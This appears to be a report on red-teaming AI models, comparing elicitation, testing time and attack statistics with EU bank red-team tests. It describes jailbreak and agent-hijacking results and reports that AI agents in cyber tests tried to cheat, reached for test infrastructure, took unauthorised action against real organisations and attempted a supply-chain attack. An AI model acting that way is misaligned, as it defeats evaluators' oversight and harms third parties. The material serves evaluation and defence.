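Testers of a language model have to bring out its full ability, which is called elicitation, whereas a tester who attacks a payment server doesn't first have to help it process payments well. A language model may fail a task because the instructions were poor, a tool broke, the model refused or the test ended too early, and a more skilled or patient tester might get the same model to succeed. A team that does elicitation badly can therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

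Let M be the set of methods that the testers try, where each method m is a combination of instructions, tools and computing budget. If s(m) is the model's success rate under that method, the most they can report is

S(M) = max s(m), over all m in M

Enlarging M, like enlarging Φ, can never lower the figure, so apart from luck and cheating, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do. A weak team testing a model underestimates a tool that attackers everywhere may be able to use, whereas at a bank it would underestimate the bank's own attackers.

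In the university experiment, Lin and colleagues tested several AI agents alongside the ten professionals. Two agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the work and found nothing. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, used the same underlying models but did not refuse. Anyone who had looked only at the first two might have concluded that those models were useless for breaking into a network.

Mistakes like this can be hard to spot in a table of scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found refusals and faults in tool use. The EU Code requires developers to give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix such problems when they might lower a model's score.

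#### Better tools around the same model

An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a way to keep track of its work. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for cybersecurity tasks, which raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

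AISI describes the gain as an improvement on its development tasks, so some of it may not carry over to new ones. But other researchers have found larger effects. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports tests on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 31 confirmed findings with a specialised scaffold and 18 with direct prompting. The older Opus 4.6 produced 27 with the scaffold, so in this case the scaffold mattered more than two model updates.

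Extra tools and instructions can also lower a model's performance. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, Codex with GPT-5, solved 77.9% of penetration-testing tasks within two attempts. With detailed security instructions added, it solved 65.4% and cost more to run, and with a different set of security instructions it solved 72.1%. A team that tested only one elaborate scaffold would have reported too low a success rate.

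#### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use, to keep costs down and make results comparable. The limit mattered less for older models because they tended to get stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. Working with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

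Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If b is the budget, the success rate p follows approximately

p(b) = a + k log₂ b

where a and k depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a little over five points for each. The first few doublings are cheap, but every further gain of five points costs as much as all the previous spending on a run put together.

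A second AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, extended the work to more subjects. It often measures ability by a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which a model has an 80% chance of success. It gives the following results.

| What AISI measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the leading models on cyber tasks | About 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours at 50 million |
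| Time horizon of one recent model on the same tasks | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
| Performance on two software engineering benchmarks | Baseline at 1 million | About 25% higher at 10 million |
| A simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | No model finished below 30 million | At least one model finished |

Longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. The tokens required grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that is twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. The budget also affects forecasts, because the trend in time horizons over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than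 at 2.5 million.

The exact horizons are somewhat uncertain because AISI's task suite was too easy to show the limits of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI reported in May 2026 that both models succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a separate AISI study of simulated attacks with up to 32 steps, found that performance also rose with the logarithm of the budget, and found no plateau.

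More computing does not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. A model advising on a biology experiment in a chat window cannot run the experiment to check its advice, so a red team assessing that kind of risk may learn more by adding another biologist than by giving the model another 50 million tokens.

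#### How much elicitation is enough

At 50 million tokens, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Repeating many tasks many times makes testing expensive. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high and falls as longer runs let the agent solve more tasks, then rises as money is spent on runs that are already hopeless. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, a failed Codex run cost more than three times as much as a successful one.

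The cheapest point on that curve helps a tester plan, but an attacker with plenty of money can go beyond it. The EU Code instead bases its minimum on the attacker, requiring elicitation that matches that of the relevant misuse actors. The test must also resemble the way people will use the model, with similar tools. Developers must use techniques that are at least state of the art, such as adjusting the computing budget, improving the scaffold and retraining the model.

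The budget a test needs depends largely on who counts as a relevant misuse actor, which developers decide in their own risk scenarios. If a developer chose a group with €1 million, the budget the Code uses for outside attackers, that group could pay for roughly 100,000 long runs at AISI's average price. A developer who stopped each run at 2 million tokens to save a few dollars would test with far less than the group could use. Because computing gets cheaper, a hobbyist may before long be able to afford the computing that such a group can buy today.

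### AI agents as red teamers

Security teams can also use the agents that worry them. In the university experiment, Lin and colleagues ranked people and agents together. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Testers lost some credit if they identified a flaw without exploiting it.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score | Place out of 15 |
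|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The scaffold mattered here too, because GPT-5 finished seventh, eleventh or last depending on the software around it.

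Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. At the time, an agent as good as the strongest people cost about as much per hour as a professional, while a mediocre one was much cheaper. Those agents used models from 2025, and agents have since become cheaper relative to human testers. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation* puts a full run in October 2026 at $112, against $1,200 to $2,400 for a junior tester covering the same practice network. That estimate is only illustrative, since the network was built to be broken into and human testers also explain what they find.

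People and agents made different mistakes. ARTEMIS could investigate several machines at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers would not load its page. But the agent struggled with graphical screens, missed a serious flaw that 80% of the people found, and reported some failed logins as successful. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was knowing where to look.

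*AI Agents vs Humans*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an experiment with Irregular in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted ten web-hacking challenges based on real flaws. The agents solved nine. In the tenth, according to SC Media, they kept attacking the main system and ignored public material that contained the answer, while a human tester recognised the dead ends and tried another approach.

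The agents did worse when the researchers gave them the whole set of sites without naming a target. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that they jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead far enough. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as with a named target, but still only $1 to $10. Real engagements are more like this version of the test, because nobody tells an attacker which machine has the flaw.

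The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a hacking contest with nearly 18,000 human players, in which the best AI agent finished ahead of about 90% of all teams. Among active teams, it was in the top 21%. Many of the players were presumably amateurs, so the result is less informative than the comparison with paid professionals.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people often held back human-AI teams through poor prompting and gaps in knowledge. Evidence from the university network suggests that people do help by choosing targets and checking findings. Modest use of agents can still be worthwhile. In July 2026, AISI described using several leading models to test a copy of its own research platform, and each model found something worth fixing.

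Researchers also use AI agents to attack other models, which lets them run thousands of attempts on a chatbot without thousands of testers. The agents' success depends largely on the gap in ability between the attacking model and its target. The target's ability alone is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to human attackers in a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort on safeguards appeared to matter much more.

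An automated red team also needs supervision. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model in one analysis of its cyber tests had sometimes tried to cheat. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. A test score is usually a lower limit on what a model can do, but a model can inflate its score by stealing the answer, so someone needs to check how it succeeded before treating the score that way.

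Lin and colleagues had a person watching each agent at all times, ready to stop it, and saw no agent leave the agreed scope. Later in 2026, however, agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI afterwards examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Human testers observe legal and moral limits that make them weaker than the criminals they imitate but safe to hire. With an AI tester, the people running the engagement have to enforce those limits themselves.

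## How much time the testers have

Real attackers set their own deadlines, but a red team has to finish by an agreed date. The security company mnemonic, which carries out the European bank tests, says in its guide *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that an advanced attacker may have six months to two years, while a red team has four to six weeks for each scenario. A test that ends too early can make a bank or a model look safer than it is.

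### Twelve weeks and twenty business days

In the EU, a red team test of a bank must include at least 12 weeks of active attack. For AI models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods. The minimum for banks is three times as long, but the two periods cover different work.

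The 12-week minimum covers only the time the testers spend attacking. The European Commission based it on experience with earlier tests, and wanted testers to have time to go through every stage of an attack and reach the flags. A test of a large bank, or of several companies together, may need longer. The control team, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority's test managers have to agree on when to stop.

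The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) does not count writing the plan or the final report in the 12 weeks. The ECB expects the plan to take another two to three weeks. With the threat intelligence stage before the plan and the testers' report after the attack, the work can take 22 or 23 weeks, plus any wait for approvals.

The Code's 20 days are an example, and they cover designing or adapting an evaluation, fixing errors in it, running it and analysing the results. If design and analysis take half of that time, ten days remain for the test itself. Developers who sign the Code commit to giving evaluators enough time, given the risk and the method, and a new method may need more. This commitment also covers outside evaluators, but not the quicker checks that developers run while a model is still in development.

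| | EU bank test | AI Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Period | At least 12 weeks | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| Status | Legal minimum | Example in a voluntary code |
| Planning and design | Extra | Included |
| Attack or test runs | Included | Included |
| Analysis of results | Mostly extra | Included |
| Scope | At least three attack scenarios | A given risk and evaluation method |

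A bank's testers have to divide their 12 weeks among at least three scenarios. If they run three scenarios one after another, each gets about four weeks. That is the same as the Code's figure, but the bank's testers can spend all of it attacking. They may also run scenarios at the same time.

Testers can usually make fewer attempts in a week against a bank than against an AI model. Inside a bank, they have to move slowly because a burst of activity could alert the blue team. They may have to wait days for an employee to open an email or an administrator to log in. Banks also forbid changes to certain systems at times, for example while staff prepare the quarterly accounts. A model is available at any hour, and testers with enough computing power can run thousands of attempts at once. They can still run short of time, for example because they have to invent new attacks, repair a broken test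 or read the results.

### How leg-ups save time

Security's remedy for a short deadline is the leg-up. The European Commission allows one only when testers cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable option, and it counts a lack of time or resources as a valid cause. The ECB's guidance and mnemonic's account together give the following process:

1. Before the attack, the testers predict where each scenario might stall. Their plan states what help they would need, who would provide it and by what date.
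2. The control team prepares the help in secret. Accounts and devices can take weeks to arrange, and a name such as "Test Account" could give the exercise away.
3. The testers try to get past the barrier themselves until they reach an agreed trigger, such as a full week of searching without success.
4. They explain to the control team and the authority why they are stuck, and how a real attacker could have obtained what they are asking for.
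5. If both approve, the control team provides the help and the testers record it.
6. The final report shows where the testers used each leg-up, so that readers can tell which steps they managed alone.

The third step also benefits the bank. In one test, mnemonic's team needed the network addresses of an obscure in-house application. The testers searched for the addresses before asking, to give the blue team a fair chance to detect the intrusion. They later realised that they could have assembled most of the information themselves, but that would have taken time they needed for the rest of the scenario.

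mnemonic recommends the smallest leg-up that will get the scenario moving. Information is the smallest kind, followed by help with a task and then direct access to a system or account. Help with a task can also make up for the testers' ethics. A criminal might get staff to click on a link by inventing a death, which testers should not do. If the deceptive emails fail only because too few people click, a member of the control team can click as a victim would.

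#### Testers stuck at the first barrier

One of mnemonic's scenarios imitated a group that usually breaks into a web server and leaves behind a web shell, a small program that lets the attackers send commands to the server. The target had only a few suitable servers facing the internet, and after weeks the testers had found no usable flaw. Their first leg-up was information about where files were stored on the servers, but it didn't help.

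The testers then asked the control team to install a web shell. The authority agreed, and the testers used it to complete the scenario. In its guide, mnemonic calls for this leg-up once two weeks of attacks from outside have failed and an information leg-up has not helped.

After that leg-up, the exercise could no longer show whether this kind of attacker would get in. The outer servers had held for as long as the testers attacked them. But the organisation could still learn how far an intruder would get from there and whether anyone would notice. mnemonic describes the request as about as far as it is willing to go, and admits giving up some realism. The trade seems reasonable, since groups of this calibre had broken into web servers before. It depends on a careful record, because a reader told only that the testers had completed the scenario would wrongly conclude that the servers had failed.

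Both the ECB and mnemonic rule out leg-ups that switch off security controls or hand over a flag. If a test cannot continue in any other way, the testers and the blue team may work through the rest of it together. The European Commission counts this time towards the 12-week minimum, so in these cases the defenders know about the test for part of that period.

### Leg-ups for a model

AI testers get stuck too, for example when a filter blocks every request before it reaches the model. The nearest equivalent of a leg-up is switching off one layer of protection or giving the testers a version of the model without safeguards.

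The bank rules exclude this kind of help. A bank test measures whether the controls detect an intruder, so the controls have to stay on. In mnemonic's case, the organisation's controls stayed on and could have caught the web shell. A closer equivalent for an AI assistant would be to put a malicious email straight into its inbox, so that the testers don't have to get past the spam filter, but leave every safeguard around the model running.

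Switching off a layer still makes sense when the aim is to learn what the next one can do. The difficulty comes in putting the results back together. Suppose that 1% of attacks get past a filter and that, with the filter off, 10% of attacks get past the model's training to refuse. Multiplying the two gives

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one attack in 1,000. This is correct only if the attacks that fool the filter are no better or worse than the others at fooling the model. If they all fool the model as well, 1% of attacks get through, which is ten times as many. If the disguise that gets a request past the filter also leaves the model unable to understand it, perhaps none do.

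Tests on a version without safeguards are even less representative of the product, because they leave out the effort a customer would need to get past the safeguards. The version has also been trained differently, so it may differ from the product in more than its willingness to answer. Testers could follow the same order as the bank tests, attacking the complete system for a fixed time and recording how far they got before removing a layer. Their report should state which results they obtained before removing it.

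### How long outside testers have had

Many outside testers of AI models have had much less than 20 business days. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds from the same report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. The word "reckless" came from a current tester whom City AM does not name.

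Automated tests can now do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, so a shorter period does not always mean less testing. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, thought that a lack of time had affected its results for OpenAI's o3. It tested the model in "a relatively short time" and with only simple software around it, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more work on elicitation would have produced higher scores.

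By 2026, testing periods varied greatly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a nearly finished version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used six test environments and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days.

Other projects lasted longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month-long assessment of the risks from AI agents that four companies use internally. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

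| Outside tester | What the work covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A nearly finished GPT-6 Astra | 3 days |
| METR, one person | Part of Anthropic's monitoring and security | 3 weeks |
| METR | Internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI's models in training, testing and internal use | 4 months, planned |

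Three days may be enough to repeat a prepared set of tests on a new model, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected results. The longer projects also examine how a company uses and monitors its models, which testers cannot learn by questioning a model.

The date of a test can matter as much as its length. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for months. A problem during that period can do damage before any outsider starts work, and a longer final test would not prevent this. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

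Companies have begun to respond. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes those agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

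GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under the bank model, a firm normally has one long test every three years. Continuous assessment suits AI companies better because they may train and release several models in a year. However, assessors who spend years beside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, a risk that short visits don't carry.

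### The arithmetic of attempts

More time usually means more attempts, and simple probability shows how many a tester needs to find a rare failure. If each try fails with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tries is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 tries. A tester who makes 100 tries has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. With 3,000 tries, the chance rises to 95%.

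The same formula shows what a clean result can prove. If testers see no failures in n tries, they can ask how high p could be before such a clean run became unlikely. Setting the chance of no failures to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.001. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate just below 0.001. At that rate, 100 million uses of the model would produce about 100,000 failures.

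| Tries without a failure | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% | About 3 million |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | About 100,000 |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 0.01% | About 10,000 |

To bring the last column down to one failure, testers would need about 300 million tries without a failure, three times the number of uses they wanted to protect. No red team can run that many before release, so even a careful test with a perfect result can't rule out many failures in a very popular product.

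The number of attempts that fit into a test depends on how long each one takes. A person who spends five minutes on each attempt needs 250 hours to make 3,000. That is about 31 eight-hour days, more than the Code's 20. An agent that takes an hour per task would need 125 days to do 3,000 in a row, but 50 copies running in parallel could finish in two and a half days. Automation therefore helps most with this part of the work, as long as someone can also check the answers.

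### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The formula treats every try as equally risky, but some prompts are riskier than others. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries on every prompt has the same average failure rate, 0.001, as a model that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Testers who repeated a single prompt 3,000 times would probably see the first model fail but would almost certainly miss the second model's failures, so they need to vary their prompts as well as repeat them.

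In their 2025 paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues used these differences between prompts to predict failures that testers have not yet seen. They first estimated, for each prompt in a test set, the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities may be tiny. They looked at the largest ones, because those prompts are likely to cause the first failures once millions of people use the model.

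They found that the largest probability grows in a predictable way as the number of prompts increases. If p_max is the highest probability among n prompts, then approximately

−log(−log p_max) = a + b log n

where a and b are numbers that the researchers estimate from the test. On a graph with these scales, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they can extend to a much larger n.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Multiplying the number of prompts by 100 has halved the exponent, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. If another hundredfold increase halves it again, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts is a probability of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%. A tester who only counted dangerous answers to the first 100 prompts would almost certainly have seen none.

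Jones and colleagues successfully forecast model behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power. Testers learn much more from a short test by forecasting than by counting failures, but they need a way to estimate very small probabilities, which is far easier with access to the model's word probabilities. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. That is a fair assumption for ordinary customers if the test prompts come from real use, but a poor one for someone who is deliberately looking for prompts that nobody has tried.

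### Attackers who learn from each attempt

An attacker's tries are not independent, because a failed attempt may show what to change in the next one. The exact formula for a series of attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the attacker's chance of success on that try after all the earlier ones have failed. For an attacker who is learning, these chances may rise. They may also fall, for example if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account. Once an attack works, the attacker can use it again or pass it on, so a success rate of one in 1,000 during the search may become nearly one in one afterwards.

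A red team's record can also look stronger than it is if its attempts are not independent. If testers make 3,000 attempts by rewording ten basic ideas, and the model resists all ten for the same reason, they have learned little about whether an eleventh would work. The upper bound of 0.001 then applies only to more attempts of the same kind.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, shows how much new attacks and repeated attempts can matter. The institute tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection aimed at an agent.

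The strongest attack in an existing public test collection succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then worked with its British counterpart to create new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A developer that had run only the public collection would have badly underestimated how often an attacker with time to experiment could succeed.

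In a separate measurement, the institute repeated each of its attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25 tries. The simple formula, which assumes that every try has an independent 57% chance, predicts more than 99.99%. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others succeeded easily.

A second try takes an attacker almost no effort, so the 80% figure is a better measure of the danger than the 57%. The gap between 80% and 100% is also useful to a red team short of time, because after an attack has failed 25 times in a row, a new idea will probably achieve more than a 26th attempt.

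## What a red-team result shows about real attackers

When a red team fails to capture a flag or get past a model's safeguards, the owner usually hopes that real attackers would fail too. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The testers were at least as able as the attackers.
2. They knew at least as much about the target.
3. They were at least as patient and could spend as much money.
4. They tried what the attackers would try.
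5. The target has not changed since the test.

If all five hold, an attacker will probably fail. But any of them can be false, and readers can't check them if the report gives only the result.

### From a failed test to a failed attack

Anthropic's tests show how much the testers' ability matters. The company protects some of its Claude models with classifiers, which are filters trained to spot conversations about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that paid people to find universal jailbreaks. Participants tested one version of the classifiers with 569,000 queries, but none found a method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same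 version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anyone relying on the programme alone would have overestimated the system's security.

It is often safer to assume that the testers know at least as much as real attackers. OpenAI gave AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and versions of its models with some protections removed. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Few outsiders would know as much, so it would be unusually reassuring if these testers failed to get past the safeguards.

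A real attacker's patience is harder for a red team to match. The person who found one of the universal jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues report estimated that it took 100 hours, which is 20 hours more than a tester has in two 40-hour weeks.

Testers may also leave out methods that a determined attacker would use. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by what it would cost to get reliable help from them with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the testers ran about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks. They excluded attacks in which someone changes the approach after a refusal and tries again, as most people would. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave therefore treats a pass as a minimum standard.

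The length of the conversation can change a red-team result. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and again in longer exchanges. In the longer exchanges, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by nearly 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. Because the rate rose for some models and fell for another, adding a fixed margin to a single-message result would not give the rate for longer exchanges.

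Finally, the target may change after the test. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder. Changing a setting can affect results as much as an update does. Cisco found that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. A bank's result also goes out of date, because the bank will replace staff and software long before its next compulsory test three years later.

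The five premises compare one red team with one attacker, but a popular chatbot may face thousands of attackers. If 3,000 people each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts.

Anthropic's early tests may show a larger group of attackers succeeding where a smaller one failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the company's first classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The number of participants may not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had changed the system between the two tests so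 that it refused fewer harmless requests.

### From an expert's success to a novice's

It is just as risky to conclude that a novice could do what an expert has done. The novice would have to find the method or be given it, use it correctly, and get an answer that actually helps.

What a red-team result shows about real attackers depends heavily on how the expert succeeded. AISI compared two systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first took an expert 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked, and many novices could probably have found that weakness with a search engine. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and that time doesn't include the years the expert spent learning the necessary skills.

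A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate, leaving the attacker with a much less capable assistant. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

Developers can't rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers less accurate, because AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But AISI measured only whether the model complied, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or too technical for a novice to follow.

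A novice who could never have invented a universal jailbreak may be able to copy one in minutes once an expert publishes it. An expert's success is therefore weak evidence of what novices can discover, but much better evidence of what they could do if the method leaked.

### Attack potential

Common Criteria is an international security certification scheme under which laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and operating systems. *CEM:2022*, the current edition of its evaluation manual, has a standard way to score how demanding an attack is. It adds up points for five factors to give the *attack potential* that the attack requires. Common Criteria has since published corrections to this edition.

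| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find, develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Technical expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
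| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total falls into one of five bands: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A product passes at a given level if it resists every attack in the matching band or below. To pass at the highest level, for example, it must resist attackers with High potential, so it fails if a single attack worth 21 points succeeds.

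The points reflect professional judgement, and the manual says nobody has proved them mathematically. It also discusses the attacker's motivation but gives it no points, because motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack. A score therefore describes how difficult an attack is, but not how many people will try it.

#### Two attacks scored

The manual's own example is a terminal that asks for a pass number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 3456. If a user picks only four digits, the number of possibilities is

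10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026

where the 14 are the rising and falling runs. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets the count after five minutes. An attacker who stops at five guesses and waits can therefore make 60 an hour. On average, the right number comes up after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. A layman with no special knowledge or equipment could do this within a week, so the attack scores 1. The manual describes this as below Basic, although its table puts every score from 0 to 9 in the Basic band.

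In a hypothetical attack on a chatbot, a specialist spends three weeks developing a universal jailbreak using public information and custom software, and needs several accounts because the chatbot's developer bans some of them. The specialist then posts the method online, and a stranger copies it.

| Factor | Guessing the pass number | Developing the jailbreak | Copying the posted jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
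| Elapsed time | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Band | Basic | Moderate | Basic |

Another evaluator might score the accounts or the software differently, but the last column would hardly change, because one online post has made the attack as easy as guessing the pass number.

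#### Where the scheme fits models badly

Common Criteria accounts for attackers reusing each other's work. The manual assumes that whoever finds a weakness can write step-by-step instructions for attacking another copy of the product, and it mentions free tools that need little expertise. The smart card version of the scheme also scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. According to a presentation by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, the time taken can add up to 6 points for finding an attack and up to 10 for repeating it.

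That works for a card because a thief may have to open each one in a laboratory. Repeating a jailbreak takes no such work, so the points for repeating it would be close to zero. GlobalPlatform warns that "scaling of attacks is catastrophic" and considers remote attacks much more interesting than physical ones for connected devices. It also notes that manufacturers often patch connected devices regularly, while smart cards are hard to update. A developer can likewise patch a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't repair the copies of a downloadable model that people already have.

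The time scale is also too coarse. Every attack that takes less than a day gets 0 points for time, so AISI's 10-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks would score the same. The scale also counts elapsed time, which falls when people work in parallel. If 1,000 people attack a chatbot for one day and one succeeds, the elapsed time is one day, but together they have put in nearly three years of work.

Attack potential also leaves out what the attacker gains. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it includes this gain. The scale adds up scores for four factors: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public method gets the maximum score for the last factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential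 gets zero. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A high score means a more serious jailbreak, unlike a high attack potential, which is reassuring.

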